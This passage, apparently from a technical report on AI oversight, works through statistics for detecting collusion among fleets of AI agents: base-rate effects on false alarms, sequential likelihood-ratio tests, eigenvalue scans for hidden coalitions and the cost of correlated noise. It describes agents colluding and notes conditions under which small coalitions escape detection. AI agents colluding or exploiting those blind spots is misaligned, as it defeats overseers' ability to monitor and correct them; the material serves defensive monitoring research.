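The table also assumes that no other groups exist. Li and Peel (2026), in *Detectability of minority communities in networks*, show that small groups can remain hidden even when large ones are easy to find. Suppose 1,000 agents form two teams of 450 and two coalitions of 50, and links are equally dense within all four groups. Their formulas imply that separating the coalitions from the teams takes roughly five times the difference in link probability needed to tell the two teams apart, and telling the two coalitions apart takes about nine times as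 much as for the teams. Between those two levels, spectral clustering would merge the two coalitions into one group of 100. Li and Peel also find that the Bethe Hessian is much worse than belief propagation at finding small groups.

### Why a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high

If collusion is rare, most alarms can be false even when the monitor seldom makes mistakes. Suppose agents complete 10,000 episodes a day, ten of which involve collusion. A monitor that catches 90% of collusion with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce nine true alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about one alarm in 12 would be true.

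A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would produce about one false alarm a day. But if the monitor judges each episode by a single normally distributed score, the stricter rate raises the alarm threshold from 2.33 to 3.72 standard deviations. Collusion would then have to shift the average score by 5.0 standard deviations instead of 3.6 for the monitor to keep catching 90% of it, which takes almost twice as many independent observations. If the shift stayed at 3.6, the monitor would catch only 46%.

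An AUROC does not reveal this problem, and it may not accurately predict performance at low false-alarm rates. The best free-choice probe in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* has an AUROC of 0.91, which converts to a shift of 1.9. If its scores were normally distributed with that shift, the probe would catch 33% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate and 12% at 0.1%. It caught 45% and 24%, so the conversion underestimated its performance. With other score distributions, the conversion could overestimate performance.

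Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to verify. Mohsin and Rahman used 3,894 honest episodes to set their 0.1% level, so that level depended on about four false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, an overseer would need about 30,000 honest episodes with no false alarms. The rate can also change when the agents do different work. When Mohsin and Rahman moved another probe between committee votes and code reviews, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other.

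### Monitoring without a fixed end date

Many overseers will check for collusion repeatedly as new logs arrive. If they run a test with a 1% false-alarm rate on fresh data every day, an honest fleet has a 63% chance of triggering at least one alarm within 100 days. Rose and colleagues describe a way to limit the chance of a false alarm over a fleet's whole lifetime.

The overseer keeps a running likelihood ratio that starts at 1. After each new score x, it multiplies the ratio by p₁(x)/p₀(x), where p₁(x) is the probability of that score under collusion and p₀(x) is its probability under honest behavior. If the agents are honest, this factor averages 1, because the sum of p₀(x) · p₁(x)/p₀(x) over all possible scores is the sum of p₁(x), which is 1. The expected value of the ratio after the next score therefore equals its current value.

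By Ville's inequality, such a ratio has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 if the agents are honest. To see why, suppose the overseer stops as soon as the ratio reaches 100. With honest agents, the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, so stopping early cannot raise its average above 1. If more than 1% of honest fleets reached 100, they alone would push the average above 1. More generally, an overseer that raises the alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α has a lifetime false-alarm rate of at most α, however often it checks.

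When agents collude, each normally distributed score with shift δ raises the logarithm of the ratio by δ²/2 on average. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% raises the alarm level from 100 to 10,000. This doubles the logarithm the ratio must reach, so the alarm takes about twice as long.

The overseer can also set a lower limit. If it stops watching a suspected group once the ratio falls below 0.05, it will wrongly clear at most 5% of guilty groups. Wald proved that a test with two such limits needs the fewest observations on average when scores are independent and both distributions are known.

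If the overseer does not know who might be colluding, it can compute a ratio for every possible coalition and then combine the ratios. Averaging them preserves the strict guarantee if the overseer knows the honest distribution exactly and fixes the weights in advance, because an average of fair games is itself a fair game. Taking the largest ratio breaks the guarantee, because the overseer is then choosing the ratio after seeing the data. Rose and colleagues warn that either method can lose the guarantee, which is too cautious for averages that meet these conditions.

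Existing tests that produce p-values can be adapted too. For example, Rose and colleagues list a conversion from a p-value p to the factor 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.01 becomes a factor of 5, so three in a row raise the ratio to 125 and trigger an alarm at the 1% level. A p-value of 0.5 becomes a factor of about 0.71, so unremarkable days lower the ratio. Tests adapted with such general conversions usually take longer to detect collusion than a test designed for the specific case.

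The guarantee depends on a correct model of honest behavior. If honest pairs score more than δ/2 above what p₀ predicts, the ratio grows even without collusion and will eventually cross any alarm level.

### A worked example with 200 agents

Suppose an overseer suspects that about 15 of 200 agents are colluding but does not know which ones. Its pair detector has an AUROC of 0.6, which corresponds to a shift of 0.358. Only 105 of the 19,900 pairs consist of two colluders. A rule that flagged the top 1% of honest pairs after scoring each pair once would produce about 198 false flags and two or three correct ones, so the overseer has to combine the scores.

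The table shows how many independent looks each method needs to detect the coalition 95% of the time while raising false alarms in 1% of honest fleets.

| Method | Looks needed |
|---|---|
| Add up the scores of 15 agents named in advance | 2 |
| Scan all 1.5 × 10^22 sets of 15 agents | 11 |
| Look at the leading eigenvalue | 19 |
| Add up all scores, with the honest average known exactly | 222 |

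In practice, the overseer needs 19 looks at each pair, or about 378,000 pair scores in total. The threshold formula alone gives seven looks, which is too few for a reliable alarm in a fleet of this size.

The overseer sets the alarm level at 29.1, which the largest noise eigenvalue of an honest fleet exceeds about 1% of the time. For the coalition's eigenvalue to exceed this level 95% of the time, θ must be about 21.5. Dividing by k − 1 = 14 gives a required shift of 1.54 after averaging. Averaging T looks multiplies the single-look shift of 0.358 by √T, so T must be at least (1.54/0.358)², or about 18.4, which rounds up to 19 looks.

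If the overseer scores only a random half of the pairs in each look, it needs about twice as many looks, in line with the formula from Saade and Lelarge for two groups with weak scores.

Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% raises the number of looks required only from 19 to about 22, because the largest eigenvalue varies very little between honest fleets. The same change nearly doubled the number of looks for a monitor that judged each episode by a single score.

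After 19 looks, the leading eigenvector should also identify most of the coalition. By the large-population formulas, the 15 agents with the largest entries would include about 14 colluders and one honest agent.

The overseer can then confirm its suspicion on fresh data by fixing the list of 15 agents and starting a new likelihood ratio at 1, using only new scores for the 105 pairs on the list. If 14 of the 15 are colluders, each look adds about 4.9 to the logarithm of the ratio on average. The alarm level of 10,000 has a logarithm of 9.2, so two or three more looks would usually be enough. For any list fixed before the new scores arrive, an honest fleet has at most a 0.01% chance of triggering this second alarm. But if the 15 agents stand out because they share a base model, the shared model will affect the new scores too, so the score distribution assumed for honest agents has to account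 for it.

### When successive looks are correlated

The 19 looks must be independent of one another. If two agents often use similar phrases for innocent reasons, their score may be too high in every look, and averaging will not remove this error. Suppose the noise in any two looks at the same pair has correlation r. Then T looks are worth only

T / (1 + (T − 1)r)

independent ones, and this number never exceeds 1/r. If the correlation instead fades with time, collecting more looks always helps eventually. The table shows how many looks the eigenvalue test needs in the example, assuming that errors for different pairs are still independent.

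| Correlation of the noise | Looks needed |
|---|---|
| None | 19 |
| 0.5 between successive looks, halving with each further look | 54 |
| 0.9 between successive looks, falling by 10% with each further look | about 340 |
| 0.02 between any two looks | 29 |
| 0.05 between any two looks | about 220 |
| 0.10 between any two looks | No number is enough |

A small lasting correlation can therefore do more harm than a large temporary one. At a lasting correlation of 0.1, even unlimited looks provide only as much information as ten independent ones, which is also slightly too little to scan all sets of 15 agents. Two looks would still be enough to test 15 agents named in advance.

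Overlooking the correlation is worse, because it causes false alarms. With a lasting correlation of 0.05, the variance of a 19-look average is 1.9 times as large as the overseer assumes. The noise eigenvalues then extend to about 39 instead of 28. The alarm level is 29.1, so practically every honest fleet would trigger the alarm. Even with a correlation of 0.01, most honest fleets would trigger it.

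The overseer can avoid this by measuring the spread of the averaged scores across all 19,900 pairs and using that spread to set the alarm level. The 105 colluding pairs are too few to change the spread much. To reduce the correlation itself, the overseer can vary the tasks between looks, or it can compute each pair's average score over a period when it knows the agents were honest and subtract that average from the pair's scores.
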